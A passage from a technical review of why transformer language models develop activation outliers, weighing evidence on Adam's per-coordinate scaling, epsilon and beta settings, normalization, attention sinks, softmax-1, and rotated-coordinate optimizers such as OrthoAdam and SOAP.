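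One likely reason ε = 10⁻⁵ had so much more effect at 7 billion parameters is that individual gradients are smaller in larger models. Suppose the whole gradient vector has length 1, the limit that He and colleagues imposed in their 130-million-parameter runs. Its typical entry is then about 1/√(125 million) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵ in the small model and 1/√(7 billion) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the large one. An ε of 10⁻⁵ shortens the typical step by about 10% in the small model and 45% in the large one. If this is right, the useful value of ε depends on the size of the gradients, and no single value will work for every model.

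These experiments support the view that Adam's separate scales contribute to the outliers, because larger values of ε reduced kurtosis in every block and at every size. They don't show how much of the reduction comes from making the scales more equal. Singh built an optimizer that could answer this, but tested it only on matrix recovery. Adjusting one setting moves it gradually from ordinary Adam, which has a scale for each parameter, to Adam with one shared scale. As the scales became more equal, the solutions came steadily closer to those of Adam with a shared scale. Measuring kurtosis in a language model while adjusting the same setting would separate the two effects of ε.

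He and colleagues also found outliers with AdaFactor, which combines a scale for each row with a scale for each column. Adam's individual scale for every entry is therefore not essential.

### Splitting the growth of kurtosis into steps

He and colleagues also asked how individual training steps raise kurtosis. A step changes the activation matrix X by some amount Δ, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The numerator of RMS kurtosis is an average of fourth powers. For one token and one coordinate with value x, which a step changes by δ, the fourth power becomes

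$$(x+\delta)^4 = x^4 + 4x^3\delta + 6x^2\delta^2 + 4x\delta^3 + \delta^4$$

The leading-order term, 4x³δ, is proportional to the learning rate and can be positive or negative. The next term, 6x²δ², is proportional to the square of the learning rate and is never negative. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 multiplies the first term by 0.3 and the second by 0.09. If the second term drives the growth of kurtosis, a small reduction in the learning rate could have a large effect.

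To test this, they trained models with 130 million parameters and added up each term over the whole run, at the input to the second of six attention blocks. In the standard model, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in the fourth power, and the cubic and quartic terms were much smaller. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0003, raising ε to 10⁻⁴ and replacing Adam with SOAP each reduced both the quadratic term and the growth of kurtosis. He and colleagues conclude that terms below leading order are the key driver of the outliers.

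The conclusion holds only for training without momentum. In these runs they set β₁ to 0 so that each step would depend on one gradient. When they restored the usual β₁ of 0.9, the leading-order term dominated in the standard model. They report this in the appendix but omit the condition when they state the conclusion in the main text.

A small calculation suggests why momentum makes such a difference. If a coordinate grows from 10 to 11, its fourth power rises by 4641. When the growth happens in a single step, the leading-order term contributes 4000 and the quadratic term 600. When it happens in ten steps of 0.1, the quadratic terms add up to only about 66, and the leading-order terms supply nearly all the rest. Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over about ten steps, so more of the same overall growth appears in the leading-order terms and less in the quadratic ones. The split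 therefore depends on how many steps a movement is divided into, as well as on what causes the movement.

Even without momentum, a large quadratic total doesn't prove that a coordinate has grown. If a coordinate moves from 10 to 10.1 and back, the quadratic terms add up to +12.12 and the leading-order terms to −12.12, so they cancel. He et al. saw a similar pattern in their block without normalization. The quadratic total was large, but the leading-order total fell and the average square, which is in the denominator of kurtosis, rose a lot. Kurtosis rose much less than in the standard model. The more reliable finding is that all three changes that reduced outliers also reduced the quadratic term.

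### Large weights on the outlier coordinates

Kaul and colleagues infer from the large weights on the outlier coordinates that Adam must have given those weights larger updates than the others. Since all weights start small, those weights must have changed more in total over training, but no single update had to be large.

Adam's steps are usually no larger than about η, so a weight becomes large mainly by moving in the same direction for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 40,000 steps, the length of Kaul and colleagues' shorter Adam runs, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign could move by as much as 40. If the signs were random, it would typically move by only about 0.001 × √40,000 = 0.2. (Both figures ignore weight decay and the learning rate schedule.)

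For a gradient with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Adam's average step is about

$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}$$

if ε is negligible. A gradient with a mean of 10⁻⁷ and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷ moves its weight by about 0.7η per step, and one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10⁻³ moves it by only 0.0001η. What counts is how consistent the gradient is from batch to batch, and its size hardly matters. Under SGD with a learning rate of 0.2, a constant gradient of 10⁻⁷ would move a weight by just 0.0064 in 320,000 steps, less than the typical starting size of 0.02.

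This fits the observation that outlier coordinates carry nearly the same value whatever the text. If the model uses a coordinate as a constant, the gradients of the weights that write to it may well keep the same sign across different batches. Adam would then turn even a tiny gradient toward a larger constant into steady growth. This explanation is plausible, but Kaul and colleagues did not measure how consistent the gradients were.

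The link between large weights and outliers does not by itself show that Adam is responsible. A coordinate's value is the sum of what the layers write to it, so large values usually go with large weights under any optimizer. *S2D* makes a related claim about singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix amplifies its inputs along particular directions. It describes the directions as meaningful and the extreme singular values as mostly artifacts of AdamW. However, rotating the stream leaves singular values unchanged, so they can explain why some directions become very strong but not why those directions are coordinate axes. *S2D* also cites He and colleagues as showing that less adaptivity minimizes outlier formation, but the change from 61.4 to 43.6 in the standard OPT-125m supports only a weaker claim.

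### The decay rates

The evidence is fairly clear that outliers do not require momentum (β₁), though momentum may make them larger. RMSProp, which has no momentum, still gave a kurtosis far above the Gaussian value in Kaul and colleagues' comparison, and He and colleagues found outliers with β₁ = 0.

There are only scattered results for β₂. He et al. found outliers with β₂ = 0.999 on program code and with β₂ = 0.95 in the OPT-125m models and the runs without momentum, so outliers aren't specific to the default of 0.999. They did not vary β₂ on its own. No published sweep of β₂ seems to measure activation outliers.

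Changing β₂ does not move Adam between SGD and Adam, because the optimizer scales each parameter separately at both extremes. With β₂ = 0, the second-moment estimate v is the square of the current gradient, so Adam divides the averaged gradient by the absolute value of the current one. This differs from the description by Kaul and colleagues, who write that with β₂ = 0 the optimizer resembles SGD with momentum because it tracks only the first moment. If β₁ and ε are also 0, the optimizer becomes SignSGD, as Orvieto and Gower (2025) point out in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, and so still depends on the axes. As β₂ approaches 1, the bias-corrected second moment becomes the plain average of all past squared gradients, which still gives every parameter its own scale.

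β₂ sets how many steps Adam averages squared gradients over. This is about 1/(1 − β₂), or 1,000 steps for 0.999, 20 for 0.95 and 10 for 0.9. The choice of β₂ matters most for parameters with rare but large gradients. Suppose a weight's gradient has been near zero for a long time and is then 10⁻³ on one step. Late in training, v̂ rises to (1 − β₂) × 10⁻⁶. Without momentum, the step is then η/√(1 − β₂), or about 32η for β₂ = 0.999 and 4.5η for 0.95.

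*Adafactor* (2018), which introduced the optimizer of that name, reports related behavior in transformers trained for machine translation without momentum. With β₂ = 0.9, the typical size of the scaled update stayed close to 1, but training had trouble converging. With β₂ = 0.999, the size fluctuated significantly, and training was unstable unless the learning rate started low and rose gradually.

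A sweep of β₂ could therefore help identify how outliers arise. If rare gradient bursts create them, outliers should shrink as β₂ falls from 0.999 to 0.95, because each burst moves the weights less. If steady gradients of constant sign create them, β₂ should make little difference, because m̂ and √v̂ are about equal at any setting.

Orvieto and Gower have already trained a suitable grid of over 1,300 language models, including 200 with Adam at 160 million parameters, and varied both decay rates along with the learning rate. The best β₂ was usually close to β₁, and setting the two equal never raised perplexity by more than 0.3 across their tests with different batch sizes. They also note that decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 are now more common for language models than 0.9 and 0.999. They compared the models by perplexity, so their results show which decay rates train well but not how the rates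 affect outliers.

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* comes closer. It finds that 60 to 80% of the long-term movement of transformer weights during AdamW training lies along a single direction. The gradients of individual batches barely line up with this direction, but the accumulated updates line up with it strongly. Lowering β₂ gradually weakened the drift, and replacing AdamW with SGD-type optimizers eliminated it. This direction is in the space of all weights and may be unrelated to any coordinate of the residual stream. But the paper does show that Adam can turn gradients that look like noise in individual batches into large, steady movement, and that β₂ affects this.

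### A second effect of the second moment, in the embeddings

Adam's second moment also causes a different distortion that is easy to confuse with the outliers. A language model's embedding vectors often cluster in a small region away from the origin (anisotropy). Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace this to differences in the second moment between frequent and rare tokens.

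Their argument starts from the last layer of the model, under the common practice of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The logit of token i is the inner product of its embedding eᵢ and the final stream vector h. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the gradient of the loss for its embedding is

$$g_i = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h$$

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the token t that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Training thus pulls the embedding of the correct token towards h and pushes all the others away from it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradients of all tokens add up to zero. Under SGD, with or without momentum, the average embedding therefore stays where it started as far as these gradients are concerned.

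Adam breaks this balance because it divides each token's gradient by that gradient's own scale. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk find that Adam's second moment for a token's embedding is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, with an average R² of 0.85 in their fits. A token that makes up 1% of the text would then have a second moment about 10,000 times larger than a token that occurs once in a million, and its gradient would be multiplied by a factor about 100 times smaller. The scaled updates no longer add up to zero, so the average embedding drifts away from the origin.

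Their fix, *Coupled Adam*, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. They use it only for the embeddings and train all other parameters with ordinary Adam. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the length of the average embedding from 0.82 to 0.03 of the typical embedding length. It also raised isotropy, which is 1 when embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, from 0.10 to 0.83, and lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.97.

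Coupled Adam improved the loss less consistently in larger models. At 2.6 billion parameters, its loss was worse after 52 billion tokens (2.273 against 2.257) and marginally better after 210 billion (2.129 against 2.131), with one run in each case. The average embedding also moved some way from the origin even with Coupled Adam, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this is because the embedding and unembedding matrices are shared.

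Anisotropy in this sense does not depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the embeddings together changes neither their average's distance from the origin nor the isotropy score. Outlier dimensions, by contrast, disappear from the coordinates after a random rotation. The shared shift could lie along any direction, and it would produce an outlier only if it lay near an axis.

Coupled Adam is also unsuited to removing outliers. It averages the second moments over the tokens separately for each of the d coordinates, so the residual coordinates keep the differences in scale that make Adam depend on the stream's axes. Averaging over each token's d coordinates instead, to give one scale per token, would preserve the effect of token frequency and remove the dependence on the axes from the embedding matrix. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk mention a variant of this kind from concurrent work that performed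 slightly worse than Adam and better than SGD, but the comparison did not examine outliers.

Still, their work suggests what an explanation of outliers would need to contain. In the embeddings, token frequency causes the unequal scales, and the reason unequal scales produce a shift is also known. For the outlier coordinates, nobody has yet identified a comparable cause that makes the gradients of some coordinates differ from those of others.

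### How a coordinate comes to run away

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) write that Adam's separate statistics for each dimension "somehow" lead features to align with the axes. No theory published since then seems to derive an outlier coordinate from Adam's update rule, and He and colleagues explicitly leave such a theory to future work.

McClendon and colleagues give the most detailed account so far, studying massive activations on the token that attracts the most attention. They find that chance determines which coordinates have these activations. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, have no top-three coordinate in common. In their own model with 51 million parameters, the coordinate with the largest activation was 207 with one seed and 263 with another. This is expected, because Adam's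 update rule stays the same when the coordinates are reordered.

The outlier coordinates emerge early in training, but their ranking can still change. In the 51-million-parameter model, coordinate 221 was the largest, then 308, then 207, which stayed the largest from about step 5000. In Pythia, the ranking of the large coordinates at step 8000 correlates with the final ranking at only about 0.5 to 0.7, and a coordinate that ranked fourth for a while later collapsed.

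Once a coordinate is large, Adam's scaling keeps weight decay from shrinking it. When a gradient is small but steady, the square root of its second moment is about equally small, so dividing by it produces a full step, as in the calculation with a constant gradient of 10⁻⁷.

Weight decay then limits the growth. McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint from near the peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also fell. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of declining.

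In models trained with different decay coefficients λ, the peak came earlier with stronger decay, and its height was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so halving the decay would make the peak about 1.4 times as high. This exponent suggests that growth slows down as the coordinate gets larger. If Adam pushed a weight w outwards with constant strength c, the push would balance the decay λw at w = c/λ, and the height would be proportional to 1/λ. If the push weakens as c/w, the balance is at w = √(c/λ), which gives the measured exponent.

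Neither Adam's scaling nor weight decay explains why some large coordinates stay large and others collapse. McClendon and colleagues compared the scaled force on coordinates that stayed large with the force on those that later collapsed, and the values for the two groups overlapped.

A full theory would also have to include the architecture. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, models trained with Adam and standard settings can still have much smaller activations if the architecture provides another way to do the rescaling they otherwise do with outliers.

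## What do normalization and attention contribute?

The outliers that Adam produces depend heavily on the network it trains. When He et al. removed the usual normalization layers from a transformer but kept AdamW, the outliers nearly disappeared. Kaul et al. kept Adam and added one term to the attention formula, which shrank the largest values on the first token to about a sixth of their size. So Adam can't be the only cause. The two operations that matter most are normalization, which rescales every vector that a layer reads, and the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights.

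### Gains give each coordinate its own learning speed

The usual normalization layers multiply each coordinate j of the normalized vector by a learned gain γⱼ. These gains treat the axes differently from other directions whatever the optimizer. Let wⱼ be column j of the reading matrix that follows. The layer then reads coordinate j through the product uⱼ = γⱼwⱼ. If Gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to uⱼ, one small SGD step changes both factors, and to first order their product changes by

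$$\Delta u_j = -\eta\left(\gamma_j^2\, G_j + \langle w_j, G_j\rangle\, w_j\right)$$

If the gain were fixed at 1, the change would be −ηGⱼ. The learned gain therefore scales each coordinate's learning rate by its own factor, γⱼ², somewhat as Adam's second moment does. If the whole vector shared one scale, this factor would be the same for every coordinate.

Gains also make it easy for a layer to suppress an outlier that lies on an axis. If the outlier is a huge value at coordinate 17, the layer can shrink γ₁₇ and leave all its other parameters unchanged. If the outlier lay between the axes, no setting of the gains would remove it without affecting other directions, so every row of the reading matrix would have to become orthogonal to it. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that trained models have small gains at their outlier dimensions.

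Both arguments suggest that models with gains should have more outliers, but the experiments don't support this. He et al. compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Simple RMSNorm, which has no trainable parameters, in 130-million-parameter models trained on program code with AdamW. Outliers appeared with all three, whether normalization came before or after each block. In the pre-norm layout, the model with Simple RMSNorm had the highest kurtosis. Similarly, in Anthropic's earlier test, kurtosis was slightly higher without per-coordinate gains.

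In contrast, Kaul and colleagues found that one shared scale reduced kurtosis. The table covers only GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and no biases, trained with Adam for 40,000 steps. Softmax-1 is Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax, which lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1.

| Softmax | Normalization | Perplexity | Token kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
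| Standard | LayerNorm | 26.9 | 263.7 | 1104.0 |
| Softmax-1 | LayerNorm | 26.5 | 244.7 | 648.6 |
| Softmax-1 | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 26.6 | 230.4 | 628.6 |
| Softmax-1 | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |

The paper reports a reduction of about 40% in both kurtosis and the largest activation, but its table shows 39 to 43% for kurtosis and only 31 to 33% for the largest activation. It tests the shared scale under Adam only together with softmax-1, and reports a single value for each design.

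Changes of this size also occur for other reasons. Kaul and colleagues replaced learned position vectors with rotary position embeddings, which most recent models use to encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. With LayerNorm and the standard softmax, this raised kurtosis from 263.7 to 391.9. So under Adam, the gains seem to have a modest effect whose direction varies between setups. They matter much more once the optimizer no longer favors the axes, since restoring them brought high kurtosis back even when Adam ran in rotated coordinates.

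### How one large coordinate rescales the others

Normalization without gains still divides the vector by its size, and a single large coordinate can change the result of this division for all the others. Take the earlier example of a stream of width 1280 in which all entries are standard normal except one. After RMSNorm without gains, the values are:

| Value at the outlier coordinate | Root mean square of the vector | Outlier after normalization | Typical other entry after normalization |
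|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.72 | 29.1 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 5.68 | 35.2 | 0.18 |

Raising the outlier from 50 to 200 increases its normalized value by only a fifth, but shrinks every other value to less than a third of its size. A model can therefore use a large coordinate to control how strongly the rest of the vector affects a layer. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that outliers serve this purpose. It reports that removing the normalization eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability, while gates that rescale the vector directly avoid this harm.

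This account explains why a model might benefit from one very large value, but not why the value should lie on an axis. A value of 200 along a random direction would shrink the rest of the vector just as much.

### The Outlier Protected block

Comparing a normalized model with an unnormalized one is difficult, because transformers without normalization usually train slowly or become unstable. He and colleagues therefore designed a block that recovers the training benefits of normalization by other means, which they call the Outlier Protected block. They change the standard pre-norm block in four steps:

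1. They delete the normalization layers before the attention block and the feed-forward block.
2. They multiply each block's output by a factor β below 1 before adding it to the stream. Normalization has a similar effect in a standard model, where it makes each block's contribution small compared with the stream. The theory suggests a β of the order of 1/√depth.
3. They normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head. Without this, the attention scores can grow until the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token, a failure known as entropy collapse.
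4. Optionally, they multiply the input of the feed-forward block by a constant α so that its nonlinearity receives values of about size 1.

With X as the matrix of stream vectors, the block computes

$$\hat X = X + \beta\,\text{Attention}(X), \qquad X_{\text{out}} = \hat X + \beta\,\text{MLP}(\alpha \hat X)$$

The third step is essential because versions without it were unstable in training. So some normalization remains, but instead of acting on the residual stream, it acts on the queries and keys, which have their own coordinates.

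On a dataset of books, the new block trained as well as the standard one. Its perplexity was 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters, and the two were equal at 320 million (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9). At 1.2 billion parameters, the new block's kurtosis stayed below about 20, while the standard block's peaked at over 1000. At 7 billion, the new block's average kurtosis peaked below 10 and the standard block's passed 600, at about the same loss. In a run of 90 billion tokens at 1.2 billion parameters, the new block's kurtosis was at least 10 times lower throughout. The default settings had been tuned for the standard block, so the comparison, if anything, favors that block.

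He and colleagues describe the reduction as up to four orders of magnitude, which cannot be a ratio of kurtosis values as they define them. RMS kurtosis lies between 1 and the width, which is 2048 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, so the ratio between two models is at most 2048. The statement would make sense if their plots show kurtosis minus its minimum of 1. The peak values are a safer guide, and they differ by a factor of 50 or more.

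The block changes several things at once, so not all of this reduction comes from removing normalization. In a standard model with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues kept the normalization and only scaled down each block's output, with a trainable β that started at 0.1. Peak kurtosis fell by a factor of 10, while perplexity rose by 0.2. Kurtosis was still higher than in the Outlier Protected model, which suggests that removing normalization lowers it further.

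A second experiment isolates normalization better. The Outlier Protected models also lack the usual normalization layer before the unembedding. When He and colleagues restored only this layer, kurtosis rose in the last few blocks and hardly changed in earlier ones.

Anthropic's finding that outliers survive a change of normalization is compatible with this, because the new normalization still divided by the vector's size. He et al. suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that scale each parameter separately. They found that changing either one alone greatly reduced kurtosis, which supports this explanation.

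### Similar tokens and high kurtosis

To explain why normalization leads to outliers, He and colleagues use their identity from the comparison of Adam with SGD, in which RMS kurtosis and the products of different coordinates add up to a total set by the inner products between tokens. It comes from two ways of multiplying the same activation matrix X, which has n rows (tokens) and d columns (coordinates). The d × d matrix XᵀX compares coordinates with each other, and the n × n matrix XXᵀ compares tokens. The trace of a product does not change when its factors move around in a cycle, so

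$$\text{Tr}(X^\top X\, X^\top X) = \text{Tr}(X X^\top X X^\top)$$

Each side is the sum of the squared entries of one of the two matrices. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are n times the mean squares of the coordinates, so if the activations have a mean square of 1, the squares of these entries add up to n²d times RMS kurtosis. The off-diagonal entries give the terms that involve products of different coordinates. Dividing both sides by n²d gives the identity.

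After this division, the total is d if all tokens have the same vector and d/n if their vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. Deep transformers tend to make token vectors more similar from layer to layer, and the extreme case, in which all tokens look the same, is called rank collapse. The total grows as a layer gets closer to rank collapse, and He and colleagues argue that this tends to push kurtosis up.

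They call the argument "not fully rigorous" because the whole increase could occur in the off-diagonal part of the sum. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, the average similarity between tokens peaked at over 0.8 in the layer with the highest kurtosis, so the total must be at least 0.8² × 2048 ≈ 1311. If the tokens' shared direction were random relative to the axes, kurtosis would be at most about 3 and the off-diagonal part would make up the rest. The measured kurtosis in this layer peaked at over 1000, so most of the shared direction must have lain along very few axes. The similarity between tokens therefore limits how large kurtosis can get, but something else must align the shared direction with the axes.

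With Adam, kurtosis and token similarity are closely linked in practice. They peaked at similar points in training, and layers with high kurtosis generally had similar tokens. Scaling down the blocks' outputs reduced both. The Pythia models, which also have large outliers, were very close to rank collapse. He et al. prove a version of this link for features with a Gaussian distribution, but no theory covers real training. The link is weaker for optimizers that work in learned rotations.

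### Attention sinks and softmax-1

Attention accounts for a different part of the outliers. Because softmax weights add up to 1, a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. It can avoid adding noise to the stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token in GPT-2 Medium received 52% of all attention.

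The first token is a natural choice because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first is the only one that every token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let all tokens attend to the first ten, one of the ten still dominated, but it was no longer always the first. Removing position information from the model reduced the first token's share of attention only from 17% to 10%.

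Their remedy is softmax-1, with its extra 1 in the denominator. For a head's scores x₁, ..., x_L, the weights are

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose a head can see three tokens and gives each a score of −4. The standard softmax assigns each of them a weight of 1/3. Softmax-1 assigns each about 0.017, so the head contributes almost nothing. The extra 1 in its denominator has the same effect as a sink token that always has a score of 0 and an empty value vector. In one test, softmax-1 cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without hurting training.

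The next table compares its effect on the first token and on all later tokens, in fully trained models with the ordinary Adam optimizer.

| Model | First token, standard softmax | First token, softmax-1 | Later tokens, standard softmax | Later tokens, softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60 million parameters | 313.8 | 105.6 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-2, 130 million | 514.9 | 175.4 | 141.5 | 144.2 |
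| Llama2 design, 130 million | 435.0 | 208.2 | 170.0 | 181.2 |

Softmax-1 lowered the first token's kurtosis by half to two thirds, to slightly above the level of the later tokens, where kurtosis did not fall. The largest activations also shrank mainly on the first token. In the GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the average maximum activation fell from 7018 to 1134 on the first token and from 1015 to 968 on the others. Softmax-1 thus seems to remove the extra outliers that come with the attention sink but leave the outlier dimensions shared by all tokens.

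Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate solutions. This is well supported for the later tokens but too strong for the first, where changing only the softmax removed most of the extreme values. This difference between tokens also explains why the ablation table, which gives one average per model, shows a drop of only 7% when softmax-1 replaces the standard softmax under LayerNorm.

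*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) studies a transformer variant with an additional softmax that decides how much each earlier layer contributes, and finds both stronger attention sinks and larger outliers. It attributes both to the fact that softmax cannot choose nothing, and uses softmax-1, which can, for both tokens and layers. Because the additional softmax acts directly on what layers receive from earlier ones, this variant's outliers may depend on softmax more than those of an ordinary transformer.

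A gate that lets attention heads do nothing serves a similar purpose to softmax-1. In the OPT-125m models of He and colleagues, the gate's benefit depended strongly on dropout. The table shows RMS kurtosis with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 0.0004.

| Block | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6 | 46.7 |
| Gated attention | 4.5 | 28.8 |
| Outlier Protected | 3.6 | 7.1 |

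The gate reduced kurtosis by 82% with dropout and by 38% without it. Removing dropout raised kurtosis and improved perplexity in all three blocks. Dropout depends on the axes, as Adam does, but here it reduced the outliers, possibly because a model can't rely on a single coordinate that is sometimes missing.

### Sinks without Adam

The softmax can produce sinks under any optimizer. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which the model must combine information from earlier tokens when it sees a trigger token and output zero otherwise. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, can solve the task without a sink. The proof covers every softmax solution, regardless of how training finds it.

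*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyzes training in the limit of infinitely small gradient descent steps. In simplified models, the softmax weights tend to concentrate on a single entry, which can lead to both attention sinks and massive activations. Gradient descent doesn't favor any axis, so these large values should lie along arbitrary directions unless something else aligns them. Guo and colleagues also showed, using a small model trained with SGD, that a sink can form without a massive activation.

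*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for large language models. It reports that changing the normalization configuration suppressed massive activations but kept the attention sinks, and it identifies pre-norm as the choice that makes the two occur together. A token with one dominant coordinate becomes nearly the same vector after normalization, regardless of the text. With LLaMA2-7B's width of 4096, that vector has a value of about 64 at the dominant coordinate and almost zero elsewhere. Attention heads can learn a fixed response to such a vector, which makes it a convenient sink.

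This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that post-norm models also have outliers, but the results may differ because they use different measures. Post-norm rescales the whole stream after each addition, so without gains no entry can exceed √d, and activations in the thousands are impossible. Kurtosis doesn't depend on overall scale, so it can still be high.

### How a feed-forward block writes a massive activation

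*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also traces the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to the feed-forward block of the second layer. A block near the end of the network cancels them by adding matching values of the opposite sign, and the blocks in between typically add amounts 100 to 1000 times smaller. Massive activations therefore don't need many layers adding to the same coordinate, although such accumulation probably explains much of the size of ordinary outlier dimensions.

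This type of feed-forward block multiplies two readings of its input h by each other, one of them after a smooth nonlinearity that hardly changes it for the tokens in question. Output coordinate k is then approximately

$$\text{out}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where s is a direction of length 1 and λₖ is a strength specific to coordinate k. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s but have far larger λₖ than the rest. This explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Normalization gives h a length of √4096 = 64 at the width of LLaMA2-7B, so (s·h)² can reach 4096. A λₖ of 0.64 would be enough to produce a value of about 2620, the largest in that model.

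The trigger direction s can point anywhere, so the alignment with the axes must come from the output side, where the writing matrix has a few exceptionally large entries, each connecting one hidden unit to one affected coordinate. Adam scales the updates to individual weights like these. This is consistent with the architecture making very large values possible and useful, while the optimizer affects which coordinates receive them. But the analysis covers trained models and doesn't compare optimizers.

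### Models trained with Lion that lack outliers

In *µnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a method for training with 8-bit numbers that also removed the outliers. It builds on µP, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a model's width, and on unit scaling, which keeps typical weights, activations and gradients at a size of about 1. They trained models with roughly 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using both the standard setup and their own, and examined the activations of the 8-bit models at every tenth layer on 32,768 tokens. At every size, the standard models had outliers in the inputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, and the new ones had none.

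All of these models used the Lion optimizer, which depends on the axes as Adam does and also failed Singh's test. An optimizer that works on each parameter separately can therefore train a model with billions of parameters without producing visible outliers. At 7 billion parameters, the final training loss was 2.226 with the new method and 2.231 with the standard one, so quality did not suffer. The comparison at 13 billion is less useful because the standard 8-bit model failed to converge.

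Narayan and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Their method differs from the standard setup in many ways, including the initial weights, constant multipliers and the scaling of learning rates. It also places LayerNorm at the end of each attention or feed-forward block instead of the beginning, and weights the sum at every addition to the stream:

$$x \leftarrow \sqrt{1-\tau}\;x + \sqrt{\tau}\;f(x)$$

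In the three smaller models, τ was 0.3, so each addition multiplies everything already in the stream by √0.7 ≈ 0.84. A value written early halves after about four additions and falls to a hundredth after 26. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations persist from layer 2 to layer 30, across more than 50 additions. The decay in the smaller models would also limit how much the contributions of many layers to one outlier dimension could accumulate.

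This decay is a plausible cause, but LayerNorm at the end of each block also limits how large a value a single block can write. Narayan and colleagues show the outliers only as distributions of activation values. They do not report kurtosis or compare individual coordinates, and they did not measure how each change separately affects the outliers. Training a standard model with Lion and only the weighted additions would show whether the decay is enough.

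## Does running Adam in rotated coordinates remove the outliers?

An optimizer can apply Adam's per-coordinate scaling in rotated coordinates instead of the standard ones. It rotates the gradient, computes Adam's step in the new coordinates and rotates the step back, without changing the network's architecture. If scaling in the standard coordinates causes the outliers, this should remove them without the slow training of SGD. Researchers have measured outliers in models trained with two such optimizers: OrthoAdam, which uses a random rotation, and SOAP, which computes its rotation from the gradients.

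### A fixed random rotation

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to combine Adam's training speed with activations like those of SGD. Before training starts, they draw a random orthogonal matrix Q for every parameter tensor (a weight matrix, for example) and never change it. Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g in the usual coordinates.
2. Rotate it to get ḡ = Qg.
3. Update Adam's two running averages from ḡ and compute the scaled step s̄ = m̂/(√v̂ + ε).
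4. Rotate the step back and apply it: θ ← θ − ηQᵀs̄.

With the identity matrix as Q, this is ordinary Adam. With any other Q, the rows of Q take the role that the standard axes have in ordinary Adam, so OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, but they point in random directions. A single rotation shared by the whole model would only hide the outliers, because they would line up with the rotated axes instead of the standard ones, as in Anthropic's shared-rotation model. OrthoAdam gives every tensor its own Q, so the layers share no preferred axis along which their contributions could add up.

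OrthoAdam is also closely related to Anthropic's model with independent rotations at every read and write. If the weights are written as θ = Qᵀφ, the gradient with respect to φ is Qg, where g is the gradient with respect to θ. OrthoAdam is therefore ordinary Adam applied to φ, in a network that multiplies its trainable weights by a fixed rotation. If every Q mixes the coordinates of the residual stream, the two methods differ only in rounding error.

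Because Q is chosen at random, the earlier prediction for equivariant optimizers also applies to OrthoAdam. With Gaussian starting weights and single-scale normalization, token kurtosis should stay near 3. To see why, suppose we rotate the parameters and the loss by R and replace Q with QRᵀ. The new gradient is Rg, and QRᵀRg = Qg, so Adam computes the same s̄ as before. Rotating it back gives RQᵀs̄, which is the old update rotated by R. Since QRᵀ is as likely a draw as Q, no direction is special on average over draws of Q.

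### A rotation learned from the gradients

SOAP, which Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds its rotations during training. For a weight matrix with gradient G, it keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, the same two matrices that Shampoo uses. Let the columns of Q_L and Q_R be their eigenvectors. SOAP runs Adam on the rotated gradient

$$G' = Q_L^\top\, G\, Q_R$$

and turns the resulting step S back into Q_L S Q_Rᵀ.

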